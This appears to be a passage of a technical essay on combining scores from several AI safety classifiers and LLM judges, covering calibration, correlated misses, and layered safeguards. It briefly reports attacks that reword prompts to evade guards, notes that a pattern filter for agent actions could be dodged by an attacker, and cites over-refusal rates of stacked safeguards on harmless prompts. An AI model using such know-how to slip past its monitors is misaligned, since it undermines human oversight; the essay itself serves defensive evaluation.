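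With more guards, it is easier to add logarithms. The sum starts with the log of the base-rate odds and adds one term per source (*Split the Labor*, 2026). A guard that processed the reply without flagging it also contributes a term, because the absence of a flag is evidence against a violation. At the rates Hu measured for Llama Guard 3, a flag multiplies the odds by about 13.6, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.36.

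*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves the rule for combining judges that only answer yes or no. If a judge has accuracy a on both violations and harmless cases, a yes multiplies the odds of a violation by a/(1 − a), and a no divides them by the same number. Two yes answers from judges with 80% accuracy therefore multiply the odds by 16. At a base rate of 1%, the odds become 16 to 99, which is a probability of 0.14. Treating each yes as a calibrated score of 0.8 would wrongly give 0.9994.

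The same error can occur with scores, because the base rate in the formula has to be that of the data on which the scores are calibrated. If both guards' scores are 0.8, calibrated on a benchmark that is half harmful, each has a likelihood ratio of 4. The right answer for traffic with 1% violations is then again 0.14, provided that the scores within each class are distributed the same way in the traffic as in the benchmark. Putting the raw scores into the formula with a base rate of 0.01 would give 0.9994.

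Even finding two guards calibrated for the same traffic may be difficult. *UniGuard* (2026) compared public guard models across several kinds of input, such as single prompts, whole conversations and records of AI agents' actions. Every model had an ECE above 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input.

### When the guards share evidence

Suppose the second guard is a copy of the first. If the first gives 1,000 replies a score of 0.8, then 800 of them break the rule. The copy gives those replies the same score, so the probability of a violation is still 0.8, whatever the base rate. The odds rule would instead predict 941 violations at a base rate of 0.5 and 999 at 0.01.

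Guards that share only part of their evidence are harder to combine. In one of the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, two sources share one clue, and each also has a clue of its own. In the version below, half of all replies are violations, the shared clue is right 80% of the time, and each guard's own clue is right 75% of the time. Each guard outputs the correct probability given its two clues. The rows cover cases where the shared clue points to a violation.

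| Guards' own clues | Scores | Multiplied odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both point to a violation | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| one does, one doesn't | 0.92 and 0.57 | 0.941 | 0.8 |
| neither does | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

In the last row, both guards give a probability of violation above 50%, yet the correct probability is only 31%. The shared clue multiplies the odds by 4, and each private clue divides them by 3. Each guard's odds are therefore 4/3, but the odds given all three clues are 4/9. No formula that returns a value between the two scores, or one further from 50% in the same direction, could give the right answer here.

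### What a mismatched rule costs

Each rule is exactly right for some way of producing the two reported probabilities. Tammet and colleagues constructed several of these cases and, in each one, played the betting game described earlier. The rules they tested include the geometric pool, which averages the log-odds of the two probabilities. The table shows their results converted to average compound growth per round.

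| How the two numbers arise | Average | Geometric pool | Multiplied odds | Probabilistic OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each applies to one of two equally likely cases | **4.2%** | 4.1% | −1.7% | −16% |
| Independent evidence about one fact | 25% | 27% | **33%** | 10% |
| The same, but both sources double their log-odds | 29% | **30%** | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chances of success of two independent attempts | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.6% | **21%** |

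The bold figures come from the rule that gives the true probability. The first row covers ambiguity. A claim about "Cambridge" might have probability 0.3 if it refers to the city in England and 0.8 if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the probability is 0.55. Two guards that have read the same reply are usually in a different situation, because both scores apply to that reply.

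Small differences in growth compound, so in the second row a player who used the average would have about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as one who multiplied the odds. But multiplying the odds loses money in the first row. Across the first three rows, where the reports concern one fact, the geometric pool's worst shortfall is smaller than that of the average or the multiplied odds. This could be a reason to use the geometric pool when nobody knows how the guards are related, though the figures depend on the distributions Tammet and colleagues chose.

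They also measured the effect of leaving out the base-rate correction. With a base rate of 0.3 and matching betting odds, the player's money grew by 28% a round with the correction and 23% without it. By their own formula, the uncorrected probabilities are too low in this case, because the correction multiplies the odds by 7/3, although Tammet and colleagues describe them as too high.

### Why accuracy at 0.5 can hide the difference

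An evaluation that counts correct decisions at a threshold of 0.5 could miss all of this. Multiplying the odds gives more than 0.5 exactly when

p1 × p2 > (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Multiplying the odds from two classifiers gives a probability above 0.5 when p1p2 > (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Expanding the right-hand side reduces this to p1 + p2 > 1, which is also when the average exceeds 0.5. The geometric pool takes the square root of both sides, which doesn't change when the inequality holds. For scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.55, the geometric pool gives 0.57 and the multiplied odds give 0.63, so all three lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5.

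At other thresholds, multiplying the odds and averaging the scores can lead to different decisions. With two scores of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.5, a company that blocks only above 0.9 would block the reply if it multiplied the odds but release it if it averaged the scores. Tammet and colleagues used independent evidence to simulate a system that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer. When a review cost half as much as releasing a faulty answer, the two methods gave the same result to four decimal places. When a review cost a fifth as much, the avoidable expense per answer was 0.165 with multiplied odds and 0.182 with averaging, about 10% more.

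The tie at 0.5 also disappears once the odds rule includes a base-rate correction. At a base rate of 0.01, scores of 0.2 and 0.3 are both strong evidence of a violation. Their average is 0.25, but the corrected odds rule gives 0.91.

### Averages of calibrated scores

Averaging the probabilities from several calibrated classifiers generally gives an uncalibrated result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, apart from trivial cases such as giving one forecast all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its values stay too close to the middle.

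The reason can be shown in a few lines for an equal-weight average. Let Y be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, let X1 and X2 be the two scores, and let M be their average. A calibrated score's covariance with Y equals the score's own variance. Since M is the average of X1 and X2,

Cov(Y, M) = ½Var(X1) + ½Var(X2)

If M were calibrated, this would equal its variance, but

Var(M) = ½Var(X1) + ½Var(X2) − ¼Var(X1 − X2)

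The two can be equal only if X1 − X2 is constant. Both scores have the same mean, the base rate, so that constant would have to be zero and the scores identical on every reply. If the scores differ on some replies, M varies too little.

The pharmacy's two detectors were in effect scoring the same event. When both returned 0.8, their average was also 0.8, but 94% of those replies were violations.

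This is consistent with the first row of the betting table. Each report in that row is correct for only one reading of the question, so neither is calibrated for the case that occurs.

An average can still rank cases well. When Madani and colleagues averaged the sound and picture scores, they found 45% of the target videos at 99% precision, compared with 33% using the OR formula and 13% using the picture classifier alone. But the raw average did not reach 0.99 on any test video for any of the 30 games they tested. After they recalibrated it on held-out data, it reached 0.99 for 17 games, and for 12 of those, at least 99% of the videos above that value were correct. Ranjan and Gneiting also propose recalibrating the average by passing it through a fitted curve.

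### Weights for overlap and exaggeration

Weights on the log-odds can correct some kinds of overlap and exaggeration. If ℓ1 and ℓ2 are the scores' log-odds and β is the log of the base-rate odds, the weighted rule is

combined log-odds = β + w1(ℓ1 − β) + w2(ℓ2 − β)

Weights of 1 give the odds rule, and weights of ½ give the geometric pool. For two scores of 0.8, the choice has a large effect:

| Weight on each score | Result at base rate 0.5 | Result at base rate 0.01 |
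|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.9994 |

If one guard only repeats the other's evidence, weights of ½ are exactly right. Tammet and colleagues, working at a base rate of 0.5, also found that if both guards have independent evidence but overstate their log-odds by a factor of k, the exact weight for each is 1/k. For example, two guards that double their log-odds would turn evidence of 2 to 1 into scores of 4 to 1, or 0.8. Their combined evidence is 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, so the correct probability is again 0.8, even though neither guard's evidence duplicates the other's.

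Classifiers with different faults need different weights. When one source doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, weights of ½ and 2 respectively gave the true probability, and the player's money grew by 30% a round, compared with 21% under the best equal weights.

When guards share only part of their evidence, no single weight is correct in every case. In the example with one shared clue, the correct weight is about 0.72 when all the clues agree and 0.5 when the private clues disagree. When both private clues contradict the shared one, no positive weight works, because the correct probability is on the other side of 0.5 from both scores. Tammet and colleagues found that the best single weight in this setting was 0.6, and that it still fell short of the true probabilities. Doing better requires knowing which evidence the guards share or measuring how often they are wrong together.

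### R²-Guard

R²-Guard combines scores for several kinds of harm, and for harm in general, into one probability that a prompt or response is unsafe. It does so by connecting the categories with logical rules. As Kang and Li (2025) describe it in *R2-Guard*, the system works in four steps:

1. Existing classifiers score the text for each category, such as "self-harm" or "sexual", and for "unsafe" itself.
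2. The system lists every possible world for these statements, as ProbLog does. It gives each world a starting value by multiplying the scores as if the statements were independent.
3. It multiplies that value by e^w for every safety rule that holds in the world, where w is the rule's weight.
4. It adds up the values of the worlds in which "unsafe" is true and divides by the total for all worlds.

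One way to combine the classifiers' scores is a Markov logic network, a probabilistic graphical model that represents how uncertain statements depend on one another. One such network has 52 rules, of which 35 are direct, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and 17 relate categories to each other, such as "self-harm intent implies self-harm". In one example, about a person who wants to hurt herself after a drunken sexual encounter, the category scores were between 0.32 and 0.45 and the "unsafe" score was 0.48. The rules raised the final output to 0.63.

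The number of worlds doubles with every category, so Kang and Li also built a faster version, a probabilistic circuit that groups related categories and processes one group at a time. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that this cut reasoning time from 112 to 6 milliseconds per input (Kang and Li, 2024).

Kang and Li's main results are about ranking, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when unsafe items score above safe ones. Averaged over six datasets, AUPRC was 0.882 for both versions of R²-Guard and 0.833 for taking the highest category score from the same classifiers. Using only the direct rules gave 0.841, so most of the gain came from adding the rules between categories. This is good evidence that relations between categories contain useful information, but the comparison does not include an ordinary regression fitted to the same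 scores, which might have captured some of those relations without rules.

Kang and Li also tested prompts with added text designed to deceive safety systems. At a threshold of 0.5, R²-Guard detected 98.7% of them on average, compared with 74.7% for the highest category score. All the prompts in this test were unsafe, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In the earlier version of the paper, detection fell to about 58% and 37% under two attacks that reword the whole prompt. Kang and Li note, however, that rewording may make a prompt less harmful, for example by changing a gun to a water gun.

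### Probability or well-ordered score?

Neither kind of test shows whether R²-Guard's output is a calibrated probability. Squaring every output would turn 0.8 into 0.64 but leave the AUPRC unchanged. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which combines answers from several language models, likewise notes that its weighted score can rank candidates without being a probability.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee calibration either, even with perfect inputs. Suppose the scores for some group of texts are 0.5 for "self-harm" and 0.8 for "unsafe", and both are correct given all the available scores. Self-harm is always unsafe, and the only rule says so, with a weight of 1:

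| Self-harm | Unsafe | Starting value | Rule holds | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4 | yes | 1.09 |
| yes | no | 0.1 | no | 0.10 |
| no | yes | 0.4 | yes | 1.09 |
| no | no | 0.1 | yes | 0.27 |

The output is 2.17/2.55 = 0.85, although the correct probability is 0.8. Multiplying the scores assigns 10% of the probability to an impossible world, in which the content is self-harm but also safe. The rule then reduces that world's share, which lowers only the probability of "safe". Increasing the rule's weight makes the error worse, and the output approaches 0.89.

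Calibration also depends on how the weights are chosen. One of Kang and Li's methods needs no labelled texts. It generates random category scores, labels a case unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5, and fits the weights to those labels. A case whose highest score is 0.51 therefore counts as certainly unsafe, and one at 0.49 as certainly safe, so the system learns to reproduce a threshold instead of an observed frequency. The other method fits the weights to real labelled texts with a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities. Its output may be roughly calibrated for similar texts, but confirming this would require comparing the output with observed frequencies.

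Liu and colleagues recommend that developers publish such a check with every guard model they release. Without one, R²-Guard's score of 0.63 is useful for deciding which texts to review first, but a company shouldn't treat it as a 63% chance that a text is unsafe.

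## How often safety classifiers fail together

The right way to combine two classifiers' scores depends on how often both are wrong about the same reply. If each misses 10% of violations and their misses are independent, only 1% of violations get past both. In most measurements so far, joint misses are several times more common than they would be if misses were independent, even when different companies built the classifiers.

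### Some inputs are hard for every detector

Suppose half of all violations of the dose rule state the dose in plain words, and a typical guard misses 1% of them. The other half use slang, and a typical guard misses 19% of those. Two teams build guards separately, so within each half, a miss by one guard doesn't change the chance that the other misses.

| Violations | One guard misses | Both guards miss |
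|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Slang | 0.19 | 0.0361 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.0181 |

Each guard misses 10% of violations overall, and both miss 1.81%, compared with the 1% that multiplying their miss rates would give. When one guard misses a violation, there is a 95% chance that it is in slang, which raises the other guard's chance of missing it from 10% to 18.1%.

For the general rule, let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the detectors developers might build that would err on x. Two separately built detectors both err on x with probability θ(x)². The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so across all inputs

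joint miss rate = (mean miss rate)² + variance of θ

In the example this is 0.10² + 0.09² = 0.01 + 0.0081. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived this result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for critical systems that run several versions of a program at once and let them vote. They also proved that failures are independent only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Building detectors separately therefore doesn't make their failures independent.

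The error from multiplying the detectors' miss rates grows with the number of detectors. In the example, multiplying understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 1.8 for two guards, 3.4 for three and 12 for five. The error is this large even though two guards' misses are only weakly correlated, with a phi coefficient of 0.0081/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 by the covariance formula given earlier for conditions.

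Different inputs may be hard for detectors that work in different ways. The formula then uses the covariance between the two difficulties in place of the variance, and this covariance can be negative. If a keyword filter missed 1% of the slang and 19% of the plain wording, the filter and a guard would both miss only 0.19% of violations, far less than if their misses were independent.

Whether shared errors do harm depends on how a system uses its detectors. Suppose two detectors each err on 10% of violations:

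| System | Violations missed if errors are independent | Violations missed if errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Two guards for the same rule, block if either flags | 1% | 10% |
| A dose detector and a referral detector, block only if both flag | 19% | 10% |

In the second system, a violation gets through if either detector errs, so it is better for both errors to fall on the same reply. The measurements below are all of safety classifiers that look for the same problem, as in the first system.

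### The software experiments

The best-known test of independence came from software engineering. Knight and Leveson reported it in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

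Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, some students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared course is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were simply harder than others, as in the difficulty model.

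Knight and Leveson drew limited conclusions because the experiment used one small application and most of the students had little professional experience. The result showed that the gain from running several versions could be smaller than independence predicts, not that running them was useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

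Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages.

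Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other two members of a group can usually outvote it. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that two members shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but 10,296 of these included at least two of the 27 programs that had no failures, which guaranteed a correct majority whatever the third program did.

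### Shared errors among language models

Much of the evidence on how often language models fail together comes from tasks other than safety classification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and architectures.

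These percentages have no direct equivalent for yes/no detectors, because two detectors that are both wrong about an input always give the same wrong answer. The percentages show that models from different companies make similar errors, but they don't measure how often two models are both wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often language models acting as judges make errors together. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators chose counted as correct. The judges erred on 32% of items on average, so if their errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong on the same item. They were all wrong on 51 items. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

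The average phi coefficient between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the actual number of judges. Each judge's result on an item is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and each result has variance v. If the errors are independent, the average of k results has variance v/k. If every pair of judges has correlation φ, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have this variance, which gives the formula. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, it is 9/4.13 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation moves the effective number toward 1/φ, so it can never rise above about 2.6.

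The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, and it describes only the variance of the average, so it can't replace a count of joint failures. If 2.18 independent judges each erred on 32% of items, the chance that all of them erred would be about 8.6% under the power rule, but Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by running five open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges judged which response was better in each of 1,133 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they were equivalent to 2.9.

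More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of the same 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three counted as only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of 11 that mixed frontier and open-weight models counted as 3.8 independent judges but was right only 91.5% of the time.

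Wrong reference labels can make judges appear to share errors, especially when the judges are accurate. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges otherwise err independently on 5% of pairs. When both judges are right but the label is wrong, both are marked wrong, and the correlation between their recorded errors is about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their ten open-weight judges. But those judges erred on more than a third of pairs, so label errors affected them less than they would affect frontier models. Ambiguous items cause a similar problem in Kohli's data, where a third of the items were drawn from those that annotators disagreed on most.

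Bhardwaj and colleagues studied 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another and a fixed program scored the results. They varied whether the two agents shared a model. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from another company did not reduce it significantly further. A team that runs one model twice with different prompts should therefore expect much less protection than from two different models, though a handoff between agents differs from two detectors reading the same text separately.

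### When phi misleads

Even perfect dependence can give a φ well below 1 when one detector misses far more than the other. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one fault made one program fail on 231 tests and another program fail on 37. The first failed every time the second did, yet φ between these failures is only 0.40.

This can make the less useful of two pairs look more independent:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
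|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 10% and 10% | 1% and 10% |
| Both miss | 5.5% | 1% |
| φ between misses | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches | 45% | 0% |

Choosing by φ alone would favor pair B, in which the second detector adds nothing. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' data, φ likewise ranked two conditions in the wrong order because the agents failed at different rates. Dividing φ by the highest value that the two miss rates allow gives 0.5 for pair A and 1 for pair B, which puts them in the right order. The last row of the table is simpler still, and a team can use it directly to decide whether to add a detector.

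### Measurements on safety classifiers

Two studies from late 2026 counted how often detectors missed the same cases on safety tasks. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability of a safety label, alongside two open guard models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared language models acting as judges with a filter of 174 fixed text patterns. Both check an AI agent's actions before they run, for example to stop the agent from deleting a database.

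| Detectors | Harmful cases | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev and Llama Guard 3 | 267 responses | 11.2% and 10.9% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Jev and WildGuard | 267 responses | 11.2% and 12.4% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Two language-model judges | 560 actions | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern filter and one judge | 560 actions | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

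In each of the first three rows, each detector missed about half of the violations that the other missed, and φ is between 0.43 and 0.45. Adding a second detector of this kind roughly halves the number of misses, whereas it would cut them by about 90% if the two detectors' misses were independent.

In the first two rows, a miss means that the classifier passed a harmful response as safe with high confidence. Such errors are especially awkward for a company that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model, because the missed responses never reach that model. The stronger model might miss them too. Lee and colleagues gave other language models, including frontier ones, ten responses that Jev had confidently passed and human annotators had labelled harmful. No model caught more than one. Requiring Jev to be at least 99% confident, instead of 93%, reduced its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful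 responses, but 63% of all responses then had to go to the stronger model.

Jev was also the best calibrated of the three classifiers, with an ECE of 0.014 on this data, against 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. But a well-calibrated classifier can still miss violations with high confidence, and its calibration doesn't show whether another classifier will miss the same responses.

The pattern filter and the judges rarely missed the same actions, which the difficulty model allows for detectors that work differently. Yang also tested adding either the filter or a fourth judge to each of the four possible panels of three judges. The filter caught 86 of the panels' misses in total, and the fourth judge caught 22. (These totals count an action as missed if the system only referred it to a human.) Judges from different companies were not clearly more independent of each other than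 judges from the same company.

A filter needs a low miss rate of its own, even if its errors overlap little with a judge's. On a separate set of 87 dangerous actions, mostly involving cloud and software infrastructure, the filter missed 53%, so it would let through about half of what a judge missed even if their errors were independent. Improving a detector also doesn't always improve the system. Adding patterns to the filter cut its miss rate by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any of the three-judge panels had missed.

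Yang does not claim that the filter and the judges are independent. The table's last row has only seven joint misses, too few to rule out moderate dependence in either direction. All the actions were written in advance, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

Both studies leave open why detectors fail together. Yang estimated that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses among judges, depending on which other detectors he used to measure it. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The two estimates needn't conflict, since an item can be easy for people and hard for language models. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty includes anything that makes detectors likely to err on an input, even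 a shared gap in their training data. The cause matters for reducing the joint miss rate, though not for calculating it. A detector trained on different data could make up for a shared gap in training data, but not for an ambiguous definition of harm.

Further training can have a similar drawback. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If several developers train their guards on the same public collection of missed violations, each guard will miss fewer, but those it still misses may be the ones that are hard for all the guards to detect.

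### When one safeguard changes what another sees

When any one of several safeguards can block a reply, a violation gets through only if all of them miss it, so shared misses do harm. Shared false alarms are better than separate ones, because a single false alarm is enough to block the reply to a harmless prompt, and fewer harmless prompts are affected when the false alarms overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured false refusals for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. Five of the safeguards inspect a prompt, a response or the chatbot's internal activity, and can block the request. A sixth adds an instruction encouraging the chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The seventh sends the chatbot several copies of the prompt with some characters changed, then takes a majority vote over the responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a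 false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the chatbot refused.

| Share of harmless prompts refused | 100 prompts written to match harmful ones | 400 prompts from OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard with the most refusals, alone | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| At least one safeguard, each tested alone | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Prediction if refusals were independent | 0.81 | 0.97 |
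| All seven together | 0.83 | 0.995 |

The second row is the logical OR of seven separate tests on the same prompts. Its value is lower than it would be if the tests were independent, because the safeguards refused many of the same prompts.

The safeguards' own refusals overlap less than the table suggests, because the chatbot refused 8 of the 100 matched prompts with no safeguard. Those refusals are included in every safeguard's rate, so multiplying the seven rates counts them seven times. If each safeguard's refusals include those eight prompts, counting them once lowers the prediction under independence from 0.81 to about 0.68. The same correction for OR-Bench, where the chatbot alone refused 16%, lowers it from 0.97 to 0.92.

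For the matched prompts, it is a coincidence that the assembled system's refusal rate of 0.83 is close to the 0.81 predicted by assuming independence. The separate tests show which prompts each safeguard refused, so their overlap is known, and at least one safeguard refused 0.60 of the prompts. The assembled system refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested separately.

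Logical OR assumes that each detector gives the same verdict whether or not the others are running. This is true of two guards that read the same finished text. It fails when a safeguard changes the prompt or the way the chatbot generates its response. Let R(x) mean that the chatbot refuses prompt x, let B(x) be the prompt with some characters changed, and let C(x) be the prompt with the added instruction. Testing the two safeguards separately measures

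R(B(x)) OR R(C(x))

but running both measures

R(C(B(x)))

A chatbot might answer a slightly garbled question, or a clear one when told to be cautious, but refuse a garbled one when told to be cautious. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the 23 extra refusals to such interactions. They add that safeguards that read the chatbot's internal activity can also respond differently after another safeguard has changed how the chatbot generates its answer.

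The separate results also underestimated how many harmful requests the assembled systems would let through when given adversarial prompts, in every case where the data could show a difference.

The size of the effect on harmless prompts probably depends on the chatbot and the safeguards. With Llama 2, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the seven safeguards together refused every harmless prompt. A company that uses safeguards of this type can't calculate the combined refusal rate from separate tests, however many prompts it labels. The certificate based on co-occurrence data has the same limitation, so its data must come from detectors running inside the assembled system.

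The dose rule has the same problem if a safeguard edits replies. Suppose a referral detector scores a reply 0.6 for "no referral", and another safeguard then adds "ask a pharmacist before taking this". The 0.6 may have been well calibrated for the original reply, but the user receives the edited one. To estimate the probability that the edited reply breaks the rule, the company has to rerun the detectors on it.

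## Calibrating the combined score directly

A company can also skip the derivation. Reviewers read a sample of finished replies and record whether each one broke the whole rule, and the company fits a map from the detectors' scores to that label. It doesn't have to label doses and referrals separately or assume how they are related, because the labelled replies already reflect any dependence between them.

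For the pharmacy's two detectors, which return only 0.8 or 0.2, a table of frequencies is enough. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 replies:

| Scores | Replies | Violations | Frequency | Minimum, then recalibrated | Product, then recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 0.941 | 0.8 → 0.941 | 0.64 → 0.941 |
| 0.8 and 0.2, in either order | 320 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.273 | 0.16 → 0.5 |
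| 0.2 and 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 0.059 | 0.2 → 0.273 | 0.04 → 0.059 |

The frequency column gives the correct violation probabilities, including the 0.941 that was above the Fréchet ceiling. Another sample would give slightly different figures, with a standard error of about 0.013 for the first row.

### One composed score or all the scores

A simpler method, shown in the last two columns, is to compose the scores first and then recalibrate the result. Recalibration replaces each value of the composed score with the frequency of violations among the replies that received it, which makes the score calibrated whatever formula produced it. The formula still determines which replies share a value, and therefore how well the score separates violations from other replies. For example, the minimum gives 0.2 to two very different groups, and recalibration can only assign both groups the violation frequency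 of the two combined, 0.273.

| Composed score | Brier score before recalibration | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Product | 0.186 | 0.118 |
| Łukasiewicz AND | 0.238 | 0.150 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 |

The minimum performs better than the product before recalibration but worse afterwards. Even the average, which is the wrong formula for an AND, then matches the product because both sort the replies into the same three groups. A team that plans to recalibrate should therefore compare formulas after doing so, on replies it didn't use for the fit.

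With more varied scores, the product also merges cases that may differ. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6 have the same product as 1 and 0.42, so no recalibration of the product can separate them. Yousef and colleagues prove that a strictly increasing map leaves a classifier's ranking, and its trade-off between misses and false alarms, exactly as they were. Improving the ranking requires using all the scores, for example in a logistic regression:

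log-odds of a violation = a + b × (log-odds of the dose score) + c × (log-odds of the no-referral score)

With a = 0 and b = c = 1, this formula gives 0.941, 0.5 and 0.059 for the pharmacy. The formula isn't always exact. If the two conditions were independent and each detector gave 0.8 to half of the replies and 0.2 to the other half, the right probabilities would be 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, but the best fit gives about 0.626, 0.174 and 0.026. Adding a term for the product of the two log-odds makes the fit exact. Yousef and colleagues recommend such extra terms. In one of their examples, every case with the top score was an intrusion, but plain logistic regression gave those cases a probability of 0.75. Adding the squared score improved the fit.

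A decision tree instead splits the scores at thresholds, such as "dose score above 0.5", and gives each group its observed frequency of violations. This works well for an AND, but each group needs enough labels.

Using all the scores usually helps, though sometimes only a little. Logistic regression had a lower ECE than the product on both of Ruchkin and colleagues' machines. Yousef and colleagues found that fitting several classifiers' scores together beat calibrating a single classifier's score in most of their experiments, including two on real cybersecurity data. But in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) combined several measures of a language model's reliability by logistic regression and improved the ranking only marginally, likely because the measures overlapped.

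A fitted combiner, like temperature scaling, can't separate cases that receive identical scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in text before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches).

### How many labels it takes

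The pharmacy's violations are common. Where they are rare, most of the labelling goes into showing that low scores really are safe. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, so a clean sample of n replies puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean replies, and more if the sample contains any violations:

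| Violations found | Random replies needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The team has to fix the sample size in advance, and should allow for the chance that the sample contains violations even when the true rate is below the target. If the true rate is 0.05%, well below the target, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing none.

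The same arithmetic applies to published results. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.42% for its guard, or one error in 238 harmless cases. The 95% upper limit on that rate is about 2%.

Fitting a combiner also requires enough violations. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is ten cases of the rarer outcome for each weight. With two detectors, that means 20 violations, or about 20,000 random replies at a base rate of 0.1%. With 13 detectors, it means 130 violations, or about 130,000 replies.

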